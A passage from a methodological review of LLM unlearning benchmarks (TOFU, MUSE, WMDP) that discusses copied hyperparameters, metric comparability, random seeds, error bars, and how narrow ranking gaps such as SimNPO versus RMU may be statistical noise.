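### What shared code leaves open

A library makes it easy to run a method with its default settings, but those settings may suit a different model or task. On TOFU, Yang and colleagues took the settings for WGA and SatImp from the original papers, and used a retain weight for SatImp that matched the one in OpenUnlearning. Copying settings is reasonable when the new experiment closely resembles the old one. On the smallest task, SatImp reduced extraction strength from 0.57 to 0.08 on the original wording of the answers, but on paraphrased answers it was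 0.20, compared with 0.19 before unlearning. Without a search around the copied values, a reader can't tell whether the method or its settings caused the poor result.

Even with shared code, the same metric can also measure different things on two benchmarks. Dorna and colleagues point out that MUSE's factual questions usually have one-word answers, while TOFU's answers are full sentences. Word overlap therefore mostly measures whether the model gives the right fact on MUSE, but on TOFU it also rewards matching the sentence pattern.

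Computing requirements also affect what people test. Dorna and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B both to test metrics and to rank methods. They say that an experiment with it takes about 15 minutes and 20 GB of GPU memory. This makes a broad search practical, but rerunning their settings files on the same model would confirm the ranking only for that model.

### Seeds and error bars

Two training runs with identical settings can produce different models if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the training examples and other chance elements. Few of the main comparisons show how much this matters:

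- Dorna and colleagues give no number of seeds and no error bars for their TOFU ranking, and Yang and colleagues give none for their WMDP results.
- Fan and colleagues attach 95% intervals to their entailment scores. If these reflect only the sample of questions, they leave out variation between training runs.
- Shkabrii and colleagues used one seed for every method in their main comparison.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a spread with every score, which makes it easier to see when a ranking is meaningless. On one of its measures, five methods score between 18.1 and 20.2 on WMDP's biology forget texts, with spreads of 3.8 to 5.2. The gap of 2.1 between the highest and lowest scores is smaller than any of the five spreads.

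Yang and colleagues got a stranger result when tuning NPO to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. The score started at 40.6, and lower is better. With $\beta = 0.1$, five passes lowered it to 14.7, but ten passes lowered it only to 38.9. With $\beta = 0.05$, ten passes removed more knowledge than five, as expected. The odd result could come from chance, an unstable setting or a misprint, and one repeat run would probably have shown which.

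Even a well-established result can change when an experiment is repeated. When Yang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B themselves, it scored 26.9% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Another table in their paper gives 28.2%, which matches RMU's published figure. Several gaps between leading methods on WMDP are no larger than this 1.3-point difference.

The narrowest gap at the top of a major ranking is SimNPO's lead over RMU on TOFU, 0.53 to 0.52. Recalculating both scores from the published components gives 0.525 and 0.520, so the real lead may be only half as large as it looks. If the memorization, privacy and utility scores vary independently between seeds with standard deviations $\sigma_m$, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_u$, the overall score $S$ varies by about

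$$\sigma_S \approx \frac{S^2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{m^4}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{p^4}+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{u^4}}$$

If each component has a standard deviation of 0.01, $\sigma_S$ is about 0.009 for SimNPO and 0.006 for RMU, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.011. RMU would then come first in about a third of repeated experiments. If the components varied half as much, RMU would still come first nearly one time in five. SimNPO's lead would reach two standard deviations only if the components varied by about 0.002 or less, which is less than the 0.004 to 0.005 that Zhang and colleagues found for their own method's combined TOFU score.

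The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. The forget set has 400 questions, and with an equal number of hold-out questions, a membership-inference AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02. Some of that error cancels out because both methods are tested on the same questions, but the gap between 0.53 and 0.52 could still easily be noise, so the two methods are better described as tied. Seed variation of this size can't explain the far larger gap between either of them and NPO's 0.15.

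If each component varies by 0.01, separating SimNPO from RMU with reasonable confidence would take about 20 seeds per method. At 15 minutes a run, the 40 runs would take ten hours on one GPU. Repeating all 27 tuning trials for every seed would take about 270 hours, but would also show whether the tuning procedure picks similar settings each time.
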